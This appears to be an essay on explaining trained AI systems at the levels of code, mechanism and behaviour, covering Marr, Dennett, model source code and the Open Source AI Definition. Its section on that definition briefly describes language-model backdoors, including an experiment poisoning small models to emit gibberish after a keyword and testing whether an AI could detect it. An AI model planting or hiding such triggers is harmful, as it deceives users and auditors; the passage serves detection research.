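# Levels of explanation for learned AI systems: source code, mechanisms and behaviour

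## Trained systems and the idea of levels of explanation

A level of explanation is a vocabulary for describing a system, with its own entities and regularities. The same system can have several. A doctor may explain a fever by naming an infection or by tracing what certain molecules do in the brain, and the two explanations are compatible. Artificial intelligence is an unusual case because engineers no longer write out most of what their systems do. They write code for a general-purpose network and for a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside it, then run that procedure until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples.

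There are at least three ways to explain why a trained system gave a certain output. A code-level explanation refers to the programs used to train the system, run it, or build it into a product. A mechanistic explanation refers to parts of the trained network and how they interact. A behavioural explanation refers to regularities between inputs and outputs, and may attribute beliefs or goals to the system. Which explanation is useful depends on what the person asking wants to know.

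### A network small enough to check by hand

A neural network consists of simple units joined by links, each with a numerical weight. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues explain in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) that a unit's activation depends on the weighted sum of the activations of the units that feed into it. A learning algorithm adjusts the weights to move the network towards appropriate outputs.

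Take a network with two input numbers, *a* and *b*, two units in the middle and one output:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ a-b), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ b-a), \qquad y = v_1 h_1 + v_2 h_2$$

The first middle unit has weights 1 and −1 on the inputs, the second has −1 and 1, and both replace a negative result with zero. If the output weights $v_1$ and $v_2$ are both 1, the network computes the distance between the two inputs. The input (5, 3) gives middle values of 2 and 0 and an output of 2, while (3, 5) gives middle values of 0 and 2 and the same output. If $v_2$ is changed to −1, the network subtracts the second input from the first, giving 2 for (5, 3) and −2 for (3, 5). The code that multiplies, adds and zeroes out negatives is identical in both cases.

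Training is the search for good weights. Suppose the four input weights stay fixed, and the output weights start at $v_1 = 0.5$ and $v_2 = 0.3$. The first training example is the pair (5, 3) with the target 2. The network's output is 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 1, which is too low by 1. A simple learning rule adds 0.1 × (target − output) × (the value that the weight multiplies) to each weight. So $v_1$ rises to 0.7, while $v_2$ doesn't change, because the value it multiplies was zero. Repeating this step raises $v_1$ to 0.82, then 0.892, and so on towards 1. Training at full scale adjusts all the weights together, usually from random starting values, and needs a method called backpropagation to work out each weight's share of the error. Inference means using the trained network, with its weights frozen, on any input.

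If every training example happens to put the larger number first, $h_2$ is always zero and training never changes $v_2$ from 0.3. The network then fits its training examples perfectly but returns 0.6 for (3, 5). Developers guard against such faults by holding back a test set of examples that play no part in training. A model that also does well on these is said to "generalize", a term that Räz (2024) sets out for labelled data in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*. But a test set that also puts the larger number first would not reveal this fault. The pair (3, 5) is out-of-distribution, meaning that it differs systematically from the training examples.

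### Text in, probabilities out

A language model is a much larger network that processes text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness", numbered 359, 71 and 66291. The dominant design, the transformer, maps each token to a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones. For example, the vector for "bat" may start with traces of both the animal and the sport, then lose the traces of the animal if "baseball" came earlier. At the end, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write a passage, the surrounding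 software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

Developers first train networks with up to trillions of weights to predict the next token, over trillions of tokens. They then train the model further to follow instructions and to produce answers that human raters prefer. The resulting models display a fair amount of grammar, arithmetic and tact, none of which appears in this description of their training. Keller and Eisenmann note that researchers fail to predict many such capabilities from the objective, the data and the architecture alone, even though people specified all three.

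### Two schemes of levels, on a chess program

The idea that a system may need more than one kind of explanation is much older than language models. Robertson and Wilson (2024), in *Levels of Explanation*, treat a level as a class of answers to why-questions. Answers at the same level tend to exclude each other. If lightning started a bushfire, for example, a discarded match very likely didn't. But lightning can explain the fire at the level of weather while climate change may also explain it at another level. Robertson and Wilson also mention sceptics, including Eronen and Potochnik, who think that talk of levels distorts the reasoning it is supposed to clarify. The scheme that writers on AI most often borrow gives some reason for that worry.

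It comes from the neuroscientist David Marr (1982), who held that anyone who wants to understand an information-processing machine completely must understand it three times over. His own illustration was a cash register, but a hand-written chess program will do as well. The computational level states what the program computes and why that is the right thing to compute: it takes a position to a legal move, and since the point of the game is checkmate, the appropriate move is the one with the best outcome against the strongest replies. The algorithmic level covers how. The program might store the board as 64 numbers or as a list of pieces, and it might look six moves ahead, score the positions it reaches and work backwards. The implementational level is the physical device, which could be silicon or a patient person with index cards. (Marr mentions a noughts-and-crosses player that two engineers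 built out of Tinkertoys, a children's construction set.)

Marr thought the three levels were only loosely coupled, so that some phenomena can be explained at only one or two of them. The same is true of the chess program. If it gave up a rook because this forced mate, the explanation is at the computational level. If it fell into a trap eight moves deep, the explanation is its six-move limit, which is part of the algorithm. If it stopped in mid-game because a chip overheated, the explanation is at the implementation level.

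In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) uses a chess computer to introduce three stances, which are strategies its opponent could use to predict what it will do. An opponent who takes the design stance knows the program and follows its instructions to work out the move, assuming that every part does its job. The physical stance uses the actual state of the machine and the laws of nature. It is far too laborious for a whole game, but it is the only stance that can predict a breakdown. An opponent who takes the intentional stance works out the most rational move, given the goals and information the machine can be taken to have, and predicts that the machine will make it. This assumes that the design is optimal as well as that every part does its job.

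Dennett treats the choice of stance as a matter of convenience. The same person may take the intentional stance when playing against a chess computer, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it. In 1971 he wrote that the best chess computers, whose programs were written by hand, had already become too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance. The complaint that nobody can follow what a machine is doing therefore did not begin with neural networks. Whether the intentional stance suits language models is a separate question, to be discussed with the behavioural evidence.

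### Where the code goes

These three-level schemes do not line up easily with the levels of code, mechanism and behaviour. Papers that have tried to match Marr's levels to those three put the same things at different levels. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) works down from the training objective to neurons, whereas *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI, works down from behaviour to running code.

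| | Computational | Algorithmic | Implementational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keller and Eisenmann | the training objective | the matrix multiplications in the transformer's software | logic gates |
| Ku and colleagues | the training objective, and ideal solutions to compare with | representations and processes, inferred from behaviour | artificial neurons and circuits |
| *From cacophony to hierarchy* | the input-output mapping | the information processing between input and output | for example, Python code running on a MacBook |

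The software is an algorithm in the first row and part of the implementation in the third, and the second row has no separate place for it. The difficulty arises because both schemes assume a purpose or design, not because of a disagreement about how language models work. Marr's top level explains why a computation is appropriate to a task, which requires the system to have a task. Dennett's design stance divides a system into parts with functions, and he calls function a "purpose-relative or teleological" notion. His intentional stance requires a good design, which he attributes to programmers in computers and to natural selection in living things. A hand-written chess program meets these requirements because somebody wrote the search routine in order to search. People choose a trained network's objective, but they don't assign a function to any particular unit.

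The lopsided network shows the gap when it returns 0.6 for (3, 5). That answer serves no purpose, so from the design stance it looks like a malfunction. Dennett explains malfunctions from the physical stance, but the chip is fine and the code runs as written. The network returns 0.6 because its training examples left one of its weights unchanged.

One solution is to treat the training objective as a substitute for the designer's purpose. Ku and colleagues argue for this because the objective is the one part of the system that people define explicitly, and they report a case where the approach worked. A system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where that should make no difference. When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if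 the answer was 29, a number people write less often. GPT-4 is now an old model, and its figures shouldn't be expected of current models, but the result matched the prediction based on the training objective. This doesn't show that every behaviour has such a rationale, so it is better to treat code, mechanism and behaviour as names for three vocabularies than as levels in Marr's or Dennett's sense.

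### Why the lowest level is not automatically the best

The weights, the code that runs them and the input together determine the model's output, along with any random numbers used to pick tokens and the hardware's arithmetic. An obvious objection to accepting several levels of explanation is therefore that the real explanation is at this level, and the others are shorthand for it.

The premise is right, and philosophers call this kind of dependence supervenience. One set of properties supervenes on another if there can be no difference in the first without a difference in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates this with a forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule. The copy is still a forgery and sells for less, but its arrangement of colours cannot differ from the original's, because that arrangement supervenes on the molecules.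 In the same way, two copies of a model cannot differ in behaviour unless they differ somewhere in weights, code, input or the other items on the list. However, they can differ in weights and still behave identically. For example, doubling the four input weights of the distance network and halving its two output weights leaves every output unchanged.

However, the conclusion does not follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes supervenience as "not itself explanatory". To claim supervenience is to claim that two sets of properties vary together, without explaining why. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a related point, which Lugg quotes in *Putnam on reductionism*, that a system's behaviour may be deducible from a description of its particles without that description explaining it. His example was a peg, which Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*,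 describes as a cube 15/16 of an inch across that goes through a square hole one inch wide but not through a round hole one inch in diameter. Putnam thought that the sizes and shapes explain this, and that a description of the molecules obscures the reason with irrelevant detail.

Sober objects that an explanation with more detail than the listener wanted is still an explanation, unlike a real mistake such as saying that the peg fits because it is green. Researchers who find out which ingredients of smoke are carcinogenic have learned something about why smokers get cancer, even if different cigarettes contain different carcinogens.

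Sober seems right that the molecular story explains, but this leaves open which explanation to prefer. A more recent idea, which Woodward (2018) calls conditional irrelevance in *Explanatory Autonomy*, helps with that choice. The lower level matters, but some of its details make no further difference once the higher-level facts are given. Robertson (2021) builds on this idea in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn’t physics matter more?*. In the distance network, each weight makes a difference to the output. But given that the weights along each path multiply to 1 or −1, it doesn't matter whether the factors are 1 and 1 or 2 and one half, so an explanation of the output can omit them without loss.

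The exact weights do matter for other questions. Suppose an engineer rounds every weight to a whole number to save memory. The original network still outputs distances, but the rescaled one outputs either zero for every input or twice the distance, depending on whether a half rounds down or up. The difference between their weights, which was irrelevant to the earlier question, explains why only the original still works. The appropriate level of explanation therefore depends largely on a why-question's contrast, which is the alternative built into the question.

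### Describing, explaining, predicting

Describing, explaining and predicting are easier to separate than they seem. To describe a system is to say what is there, at some level of detail. Such descriptions are easy to produce. Robertson and Wilson point out that dropping decimal places gives a coarser description but teaches nobody anything. To explain is to answer a why-question with relevant facts, in a form someone can understand. Räz observes that citing the entire history of an output, including the whole model, its training process and its training data, would explain nothing because nobody could grasp it. To predict is to say what will happen before looking. An investigator can explain a bushfire by a lightning strike that no one could have forecast. Running a second copy of a model predicts the first one's answers extremely well but gives no reason for any of them.

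Prediction matters here because explanations of AI systems are easy to produce and pleasant to believe. An explanation that identifies the causes of a system's behaviour should correctly predict cases that were not used to develop it. This suggests two tests.

The first is to predict behaviour on unseen inputs. This resembles using a test set in machine learning, but it tests the account rather than the model, so a good account must also predict the model's mistakes. Someone who watched the lopsided network handle its training examples might conclude that it computes distances, and would predict 2 for (3, 5). Someone who had read the weights, or who knew the starting values, the learning rule and the training examples, would predict 0.6.

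The second test is to forecast the effect of an intervention, a deliberate change to one part of the system. This fits the "interventionist" view of causation that Woodward uses, on which a cause is, roughly, something one could change in order to change the effect. Forcing $h_1$ to zero in the lopsided network should lower the output for (5, 3) from 2 to 0 and leave the output for (3, 5) at 0.6. The description "it computes distances" gives no basis for this forecast, since it does not mention $h_1$. An intervention can also change the code. Deleting the step that zeroes out negatives should make the original distance network return 0 for every pair, because its two middle values would then cancel.

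Neither test means much without a baseline, a simpler forecast that the account should beat. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, always predicting a correct answer is 90% accurate and requires no understanding of the model. If a baseline is right in a fraction *b* of cases and an account in a fraction *p*, the account removes a share (*p* − *b*)/(1 − *b*) of the baseline's errors. An account that is right 95% of the time removes 90% of the errors of a coin toss on a yes-or-no question, but only half the errors of always predicting a correct answer.

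Many small interventions on a large network have no visible effect, so a prediction of "no change" can score well. Heavy damage almost anywhere makes a model worse, so a drop in performance after deleting the supposed arithmetic unit is weak evidence that the unit did arithmetic. A better test compares that drop with the effect of deleting randomly chosen units of the same size, and with the effect on tasks that involve no arithmetic.

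## What the source code of a trained system could be

Source code is ordinarily the readable text from which a computer builds a program, and the text people edit when they want the program to behave differently. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, quotes the usual rule in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, which is that source code must be the form a programmer would choose to work on when changing the program. A hand-written chess program is built from the same few files that a programmer edits.

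A trained system has at least five things that someone might call its source code:

- the training code
- the training code together with the data and the random seed, a number from which the computer generates the starting weights and the order of the examples
- the serving code, which runs the finished model and selects its output
- the weights
- the harness, which is the product software around the model, together with the prompts it supplies

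To count as source code in the ordinary sense, something should determine a trained system's behaviour, be readable by a person, and be what people edit when they want different behaviour.

### Five candidates

Meta's code for Llama 3 8B, a language model whose weights it released in 2024, defines the network in about 300 lines of Python, or roughly 12 kilobytes. The model's 8 billion weights take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than a million times as much as the code. Meta trained the model on over 15 trillion tokens, which at about four bytes per token is 60 terabytes of text. Someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need some 85,000 years to read it.

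| Candidate | Does it fix the behaviour? | Can a person read it? | Do people edit it to change the behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | No | Yes | Yes, but they must then train again |
| Training code, data and seed | Almost | In pieces, but not as a whole | Yes, mostly the data |
| Serving code | No | Yes | Mainly for speed and for how it picks tokens |
| Weights | Yes, given the serving code, the input and any random numbers | No | Yes, usually through more training |
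| Harness and prompts | No | Yes | Yes, all the time |

Training code alone determines very little about how a trained system behaves. If a developer replaces English text with records of chess games, the same files will produce a system that plays chess. Serving code is just as limited, because it will run any weights of the right shape. The 300 lines that define Llama 3 8B also define a version with 70 billion weights, which gives different answers.

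Adding the data and the seed comes much closer to source code. The seed matters because the data don't fully determine what the network learns. In the lopsided network of the previous section, another seed would have changed the answer for (3, 5) without affecting the fit to the training examples. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that the seed affected how well small transformers handled inputs longer than their training examples. Even with the same seed, a second run may not reproduce the first. The Open Source Initiative notes that developers find their own training runs hard to replicate.

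People do change a model by changing its data, but they usually do so by training the existing weights a little further on new examples. They seldom retrain from scratch, which would take more than a million hours of processor time for Llama 3 8B. The weights are therefore both a product of training and the starting point for most modifications.

The harness is the easiest candidate to read and edit. Adding "answer only in French" to a prompt changes a product's behaviour within seconds. But the instruction works only because the trained weights can already generate French, and the same prompt will produce different French with another model.

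### Weights as a program, and weights as a binary

Andrej Karpathy's essay *Software 2.0* (2017) is the best-known argument for treating the weights as the program. In ordinary software, which he calls Software 1.0, a programmer writes explicit instructions. In Software 2.0, the programmer states a goal, outlines a network and lets a training procedure search for weights that meet the goal. Karpathy describes the weights as the language that Software 2.0 is written in.

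A few paragraphs later he draws the comparison differently. In this version, the dataset and the architecture are the source code, training is the compiler, and the finished network is the binary, the machine-readable file that a compiler produces. The two comparisons conflict, since the weights can't be both the source code and the compiled output. The second better fits the working practice he describes, in which the team responds to a network's failures on rare cases by adding labelled examples of those cases and training again.

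Karpathy also remarked that coding directly in weights is "kind of hard (I tried)". That has recently changed for small networks. In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, could write out a working network's weights in a single reply, without running any code. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the experiment at the Alan Turing Institute. They asked Astra for a network of 20,486 weights that plays a miniature Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against bricks. Three attempts scored 514, 550 and 307, against 517 in the MIT report. Astra did as well on a mirror-image version of the game that existed nowhere else, so it wasn't reproducing a network it had seen.

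Astra did much worse on handwritten digits, where its networks recognised 50% on average. A simple method that compares each image with the average image of each digit got 82%, and a network of the same design got 97% after ordinary training. A few rules are enough to play Breakout well, but nobody knows a short list of rules for recognising a 9. Astra seems able to write weights when there is already a program to translate into them.

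Editing existing weights shows a similar pattern. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) gave Astra 1,461 problems that involved building, changing or analysing small networks. Astra, which could write analysis programs but could not train anything, solved 83% of them, including all 448 in which the supplied weights alone determined the right answer. It solved 69% of those in which the answer depended on how a network handled real data that Astra had not seen. All but two of its 243 failures involved trained weights. Newer models did better on the hardest problems, so these rates may not last.

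In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Chris Olah compares a network's weights to a compiled binary and its architecture to the virtual machine that runs it. A binary is complete and runnable, and engineers can work out what it does even though it looks like noise to anyone who opens it. A network's weights may likewise be understandable even though nobody can read them as a list of numbers.

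The comparison fails when it comes to how the binary was produced, as Olah himself points out in a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. Ordinary engineers turn a plan into source code and then source code into a binary, whereas training goes straight from an objective to weights, and "there was never anything like source code in the middle". Someone who studies a trained network therefore has no readable original to check the result against, as someone decompiling a commercial game in principle would, and no guarantee that a short, readable version is possible at all.

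One answer is that the training data are the source code. The essay *Reading Made-Up Minds* describes learning as a compiler whose source is data and never existed as text. But source code normally specifies what to do with every input the program accepts. (There are exceptions, such as C, which leaves some cases undefined and lets compilers handle them in any way.) A dataset specifies what to do with its own examples, but for almost every other input the result also depends on the architecture, the training procedure and the seed.

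### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative had a practical reason to decide what counts as the source code of a trained model. Its rules for ordinary software require source code to be in the form that a programmer would prefer to modify, and there was no agreement on what that form was for a trained model. The initiative released version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition on 28 October 2024, as Techzine's *Open-source definition of AI is here, but data remains point of discussion* (2024) reported.

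The Open Source Initiative's answer combines the complete code used to train and run the system, including the code that filtered the data, with the weights and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. The developer must list the public data and say where to obtain them, but may withhold data that it cannot legally share, such as medical records. When volunteers tried the Initiative's definition on existing models, Pythia and OLMo passed, while Llama 2 and Mixtral did not.

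The Open Source Initiative requires training code because training isn't standardised in the way compilers are, whereas the rules for ordinary software don't require anyone to publish a compiler. It also says that training data are not source code, because people who modify a trained model don't necessarily use the original data. That is a fair description of most modification, but a less convincing reason for leaving data out, because people also use source code to see how a program came to be as it is.

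Critics concentrated on this point. FOSS Force (2025) lists the lack of a requirement for open training data among the main objections. Debian's *General Resolution* (2025), a proposal within the volunteer project behind a free operating system, would have kept models out of the system's main archive if they came without their original training data or program, but its proposer withdrew it. A contributor to Debian's mailing list (2025) gave the fullest argument for such a rule, writing that weights are enough for some modifications but don't show how the model was built or what choices went into labelling the data. The contributor added that the training data at least make it possible to find a back door, a hidden response to a particular phrase, if someone has planted one.

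An experiment by Goworek and colleagues supports the worry about back doors. They trained small language models to produce gibberish after a certain keyword, then asked Astra to tell a poisoned model from a clean one by reading the weights as text, without running code. Astra was right in all 10 runs when the poison had been present throughout training. When the poison came at the end, it was right in 7 of 10, which could easily be luck. It never found the keyword. An auditor with the training data could search it for passages that turn into gibberish. The Open Source Initiative has named what people need to change a model, while the Debian contributor is asking for what they need to inspect its origins, two purposes that a single text serves in ordinary software.

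### Recovering a program from the weights

If a trained network has no readable source code, it may still be possible to produce some after training. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a system that automatically turns small networks into Python code. MIPS was used on recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry forward a set of numbers, called the hidden state, that serves as memory.

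Adding two binary numbers shows how MIPS works. MIPS first searches for the smallest network that does the task perfectly. It then records the hidden state at many steps, and these states fall into four tight clusters. The four clusters represent two bits, the digit to output and the carry. MIPS can then reduce the network to a table that gives the next two bits for each combination of current bits and inputs. Finally, it looks for the shortest formulas that reproduce the table. The resulting program uses the method of addition with carrying that children learn at school.

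MIPS recovered a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks that a network had already learned perfectly. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model of the time that saw only examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The networks were tiny. Sixteen tasks needed a hidden state of just one number, and no task needed more than 81. Some failures came from noise, which put a few wrong entries in the table. Others came from networks that used continuous quantities where MIPS expects bits or whole numbers. The search also grows very quickly with the number of bits, because MIPS tries every way of matching clusters to bits. There are 24 matchings for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four.

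Python programs can be hard to read, too. MIPS's first program for adding up the last five numbers was correct but unhelpful. It starts from constants such as 198 and 483 and shuffles sums and differences among five variables. After a step that rewrites the network's internal coordinates without changing its outputs, the program is still correct and just stores the last five numbers and adds them.

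For transformers, researchers mostly use RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a language whose operations match what a transformer can do. "Select" sets which positions in a text each position attends to, "aggregate" averages information from those positions, and other operations act on one position at a time. To find the most frequent letter in "abaca", a program can attend equally to all five letters and average them, which gives frequencies of 0.6 for *a* and 0.2 each for *b* and *c*. It then outputs the letter with the highest frequency.

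Tracr (Lindner et al., 2023) goes in the opposite direction and compiles RASP programs into transformer weights. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes Tracr as turning operations on single positions into the ordinary units between attention steps and assigning each component to a layer. Researchers can check their methods against the original program, which they don't have for a trained network. But Tracr networks are unusually tidy, with all-or-nothing attention and variables in separate directions, so a method that works on them may fail on a trained network.

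The network that Astra wrote for Breakout is similarly tidy, with only 815 of its 20,486 weights nonzero. Goworek and colleagues asted two AI models, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, to translate it into Python without running it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. They also use the same method: they predict the column where the ball will land and move the paddle there, ignoring the bricks. Astra was much less successful at reading trained networks. It found the nine holes in one that played Whac-A-Mole and named the game, but it did not identify which action whacks the mole.

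Huang and colleagues have the best evidence that ordinary training can also produce readable programs. They trained transformers of one to four layers on short inputs, such as lists to sort or strings to copy, and tested them on inputs up to three times as long. They then rewrote each network as a program in a RASP dialect and deleted every line whose removal made little difference. They counted a program as a success if it gave the same complete answer as the network on at least 90% of inputs, so the two could still disagree on up to 10%.

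For 8 of the 11 algorithmic tasks, a network learned to handle longer inputs, and the method recovered a program for all eight. Networks also did so for 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules, such as balanced brackets), and the method recovered a program for nine of them. It failed on all six remaining tasks, where no network had learned to handle longer inputs. Huang and colleagues take this to mean that those networks contain no short program. That is plausible, but failing to find a program is weak evidence that none exists. The method also failed on five languages where a network did handle longer inputs, which shows that it can fail for other reasons.

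The first rewriting is enormous. A transformer layer runs several attention steps side by side, called heads. If a layer has $H$ heads and receives $n$ variables, the rewriting adds roughly $Hn^2$ lines and passes on $2(H+1)n$ variables:

$$n_0 = 2, \qquad n_{l+1} = 2(H+1)\,n_l, \qquad \text{lines added} \approx H\,n_l^2$$

With four heads, the number of variables grows from 2 to 20, 200 and 2,000, so the fourth layer alone adds about 16 million lines. The full program for finding the most frequent letter had 16,201,616 lines, and pruning reduced it to three. By the same formula, the smallest version of GPT-2, with 12 layers of 12 heads, would need more than 10<sup>32</sup> lines. Huang and colleagues prune in stages to avoid writing out the full program, so its size does not necessarily rule out their method. The method also requires that a rescaling step in each layer can be replaced by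 a simpler one, which was true for most of the networks that coped with longer inputs.

A more basic obstacle is that a language model learns grammar, facts and thousands of tasks at once. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that any simple program could express all of that, but simple programs might express parts of a model. Huang and colleagues' program for copying a string searches for an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and outputs the symbol that followed it. Other researchers had already found this mechanism, called an induction head, in full-sized language models.

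## Whether code explains learned behaviour

In January 2024 the researcher David Manheim argued on the forum LessWrong that AI is not software. He granted that people write software to train and run models, but compared this to a video call, which also runs on software even though the software is seldom the reason a meeting goes badly. A programmer decides what an ordinary program should do and writes the instructions, whereas nobody has chosen, or even looked at, most of the numbers in a trained model. Developers also have no specification for most of what a model does, so they cannot test it against one and correct the faulty line, as programmers can with an ordinary program. When they dislike its behaviour, they train it further or change the prompt.

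One commenter objected that a computer running a model executes code at every step, including the step that draws random numbers. Software doesn't have to be predictable, easy to understand or written by a person. Ordinary programs can also fail for reasons nobody wrote into them, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory. Another commenter noted that one could write the weights into the program as constants, leaving no separate data.

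A third commenter, gjm, replied that AI is software in roughly the way that a human being is chemistry. Chemical processes run the body, and chemical remedies sometimes help when it goes wrong. Similarly, engineers can sometimes fix unstable training by adding batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing between layers. But chemistry seldom helps explain why a person did something, and gjm thought code was equally unhelpful for most questions about what an AI does.

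The researcher Abram Demski imagined a hardware enthusiast who refuses to distinguish software from hardware. The enthusiast is right that every program is a physical state of some machine, but someone who thought only about circuits would not have foreseen that programming would become a profession, or how much more complex machines would become because of it. Demski considered machine learning a change of similar importance.

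A few weeks later Manheim restated his case in *Technologies and Terminology*, conceding that AI is software in the sense that the body is chemistry. He now argued that trained models need concepts of their own, much as programmers think about algorithms and variables rather than voltages, and suggested calling the models "deepware". He also wrote that every large software project has people who understand at least large sections of it, which is not true of a trained model. In the comments, an engineer named Gerald Monroe answered that nobody understands complex hardware and software either, and that engineers already measure how often such systems fail without knowing why they fail.

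The commenter was right that running a model is running code, but a higher-level description can still give the better explanation, even when the lower level fully determines it. It is still disputed whether this happens "most of the time", as gjm claims, and the claim so far rests on an analogy.

### The sceptical argument

The case against code can be set out in four steps:

1. A system's behaviour can change while its code stays the same.
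2. To explain why one thing happened rather than another, an explanation must cite something that differs between the two cases.
3. So code cannot explain differences between models, or between answers, that share the same code.
4. Most questions people ask about AI systems concern differences of that kind.

If all four are true, code seldom answers the questions people ask.

### Changing the behaviour and keeping the code

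The distance network is enough to establish the first step, because changing one of its weights made it subtract instead, with no change to the code.

Writing the weights into the program as constants would make the claim false by definition, because changing the weights would then change the code. But two such programs would differ only in their billions of constants, and explaining why they behave differently would still require a mechanistic explanation of what those constants do.

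Training code doesn't determine the behaviour either, since the data and the random seed also matter. But different seeds don't always lead to different methods. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers from different seeds to pick the largest of four numbers, and all of them learned the same method.

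Code also determines some behaviour regardless of the weights. The distance network multiplies its inputs by weights, replaces negative results with zero and adds up what is left, without adding a constant anywhere. Someone who has read only the code can therefore predict that doubling both inputs will double the output. The original network gives 2 for (5, 3) and 4 for (10, 6), and the lopsided one gives 0.6 for (3, 5) and 1.2 for (6, 10). Full-sized architectures also have limits of this kind, which a later section covers.

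### Explaining a difference by a difference

Suppose a barn burned down on Tuesday, and someone asks why it burned then rather than on Monday. Oxygen doesn't explain the difference, because the barn was full of it on both days. Oxygen was still a cause of the fire on Woodward's interventionist view, since removing it would have prevented the fire. The same applies to a network's code. Deleting the step that zeroes out negatives would change the distance network's outputs, so that step is one of their causes. But it doesn't explain why the distance network and the subtracting network give different outputs for (3, 5), because both have that step.

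Putnam's example of a peg that fits through a square hole but not a round one illustrates the same point. The peg is identical on both attempts, down to the last molecule, so any explanation of why one succeeded and the other failed has to mention the holes as well as the peg.

But the explanation also has to mention the peg's shape, since a thinner peg would have gone through both holes. An explanation of why two cases differ must cite a difference between them, but it may also need to cite things they share. The subtracting network returns −2 for (3, 5), where the distance network returns 2, because one weight is −1 instead of 1 and the code multiplies that weight by the second middle value. So the third step of the argument is slightly too strong. Shared code cannot fully explain a difference in behaviour, but it can explain how a difference in weights produced it.

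How much detail an explanation should cite is a further question. In 1992 the philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed that a cause should be proportional to its effect. *Proportionality* (2021) retells his example of Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck only at red targets. When she pecks at a scarlet target, we could say she did so because it was red or because it was scarlet. Yablo prefers the first explanation, because the second leaves out that she would have pecked at any other shade of red. He also holds that the second is false. As Sober argued about the peg, an explanation with too much detail is still an explanation, so Yablo's claim seems too strong.

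An explanation can also have too little detail. Sophie the pigeon would have ignored a green target, so saying that she pecked because the target had a colour doesn't explain why she pecked. Explaining one model's answer by citing code that every rival model also runs is the same mistake. The right level of detail depends on the case. If the trainer had rewarded only scarlet, the right explanation would be that the target was scarlet, and we could test this by showing Sophie other shades.

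A chatbot can give two different answers to the same prompt even when its code and weights are unchanged, because the software uses random numbers to pick tokens. Those numbers explain why the answers differ, but that explanation will disappoint almost anyone who asked. They probably wanted to know why the model gave both answers a substantial probability when another model would have strongly favoured one, which depends on the weights.

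Many questions also involve only one real case. If someone asks why a model wrote "Paris" rather than "Lyon", there is no second run to compare, so they have to imagine one and choose whether it uses the same code. Most people would imagine the same product having learned something different, in which case the weights explain the difference. But someone could also imagine the same weights with software that always picks the least likely token, and then the explanation is the code.

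### Which questions people ask

The last step of the argument is a claim about what people want to know, but neither gjm nor Manheim counted the questions people ask. The claim seems right for someone puzzled by a chatbot's answer, but it may not hold for people with other questions.

| Question | What differs | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| Why does this model refuse a request that another model with the same architecture accepts? | Weights | The two networks, or the data that trained them |
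| Why did the model get this sum right and that one wrong? | Input | The mechanism that does the sums |
| Why is the service worse today than yesterday, with the same weights? | Serving code, harness or hardware | Usually the code |
| Why can a transformer repeat a name from far back in a text when a recurrent network loses it? | Architecture | The code that defines the network |
| Why did training collapse last week and succeed this week? | Training code, if the data and seed are the same | The changes to that code |

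Code is the natural place to look for answers in the last three rows. For instance, a recurrent network must compress everything it has read into a hidden state of fixed size, while a transformer can attend to the earlier text directly. An engineer who maintains a service may often ask questions like the one about yesterday and today, because a deployed model's weights usually stay fixed while people keep changing the software around them.

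The surrounding software also matters because, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) put it in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, "only systems behave". Besides picking each token, the software in many products calls tools or combines several models, so an explanation of the network alone may miss much of what the product does. gjm's "most of the time" is therefore probably less true of an agent that browses the web and sends email than of a simple chatbot.

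### Why a complete trace is not enough

A defender of code can reply that nothing is missing from the code as it runs. A log of every multiplication and addition the computer performed to produce an answer would include the weights and the input, and therefore every difference that affected the answer.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this log the "straightforward explanation" of an output. For a network $f$ and an input $x$, it is a trace of the computation, and it amounts to a formal proof that $f(x) = y$. In the distance network, the trace for (5, 3) is short:

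$$5-3=2, \qquad 3-5=-2 \to 0, \qquad 1\times 2 + 1\times 0 = 2$$

This proves that the output is 2, but it does not show what the network would do with (9, 4), or that the network computes distances at all. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that such explanations are always available but typically not good, because they are neither concise nor illuminating.

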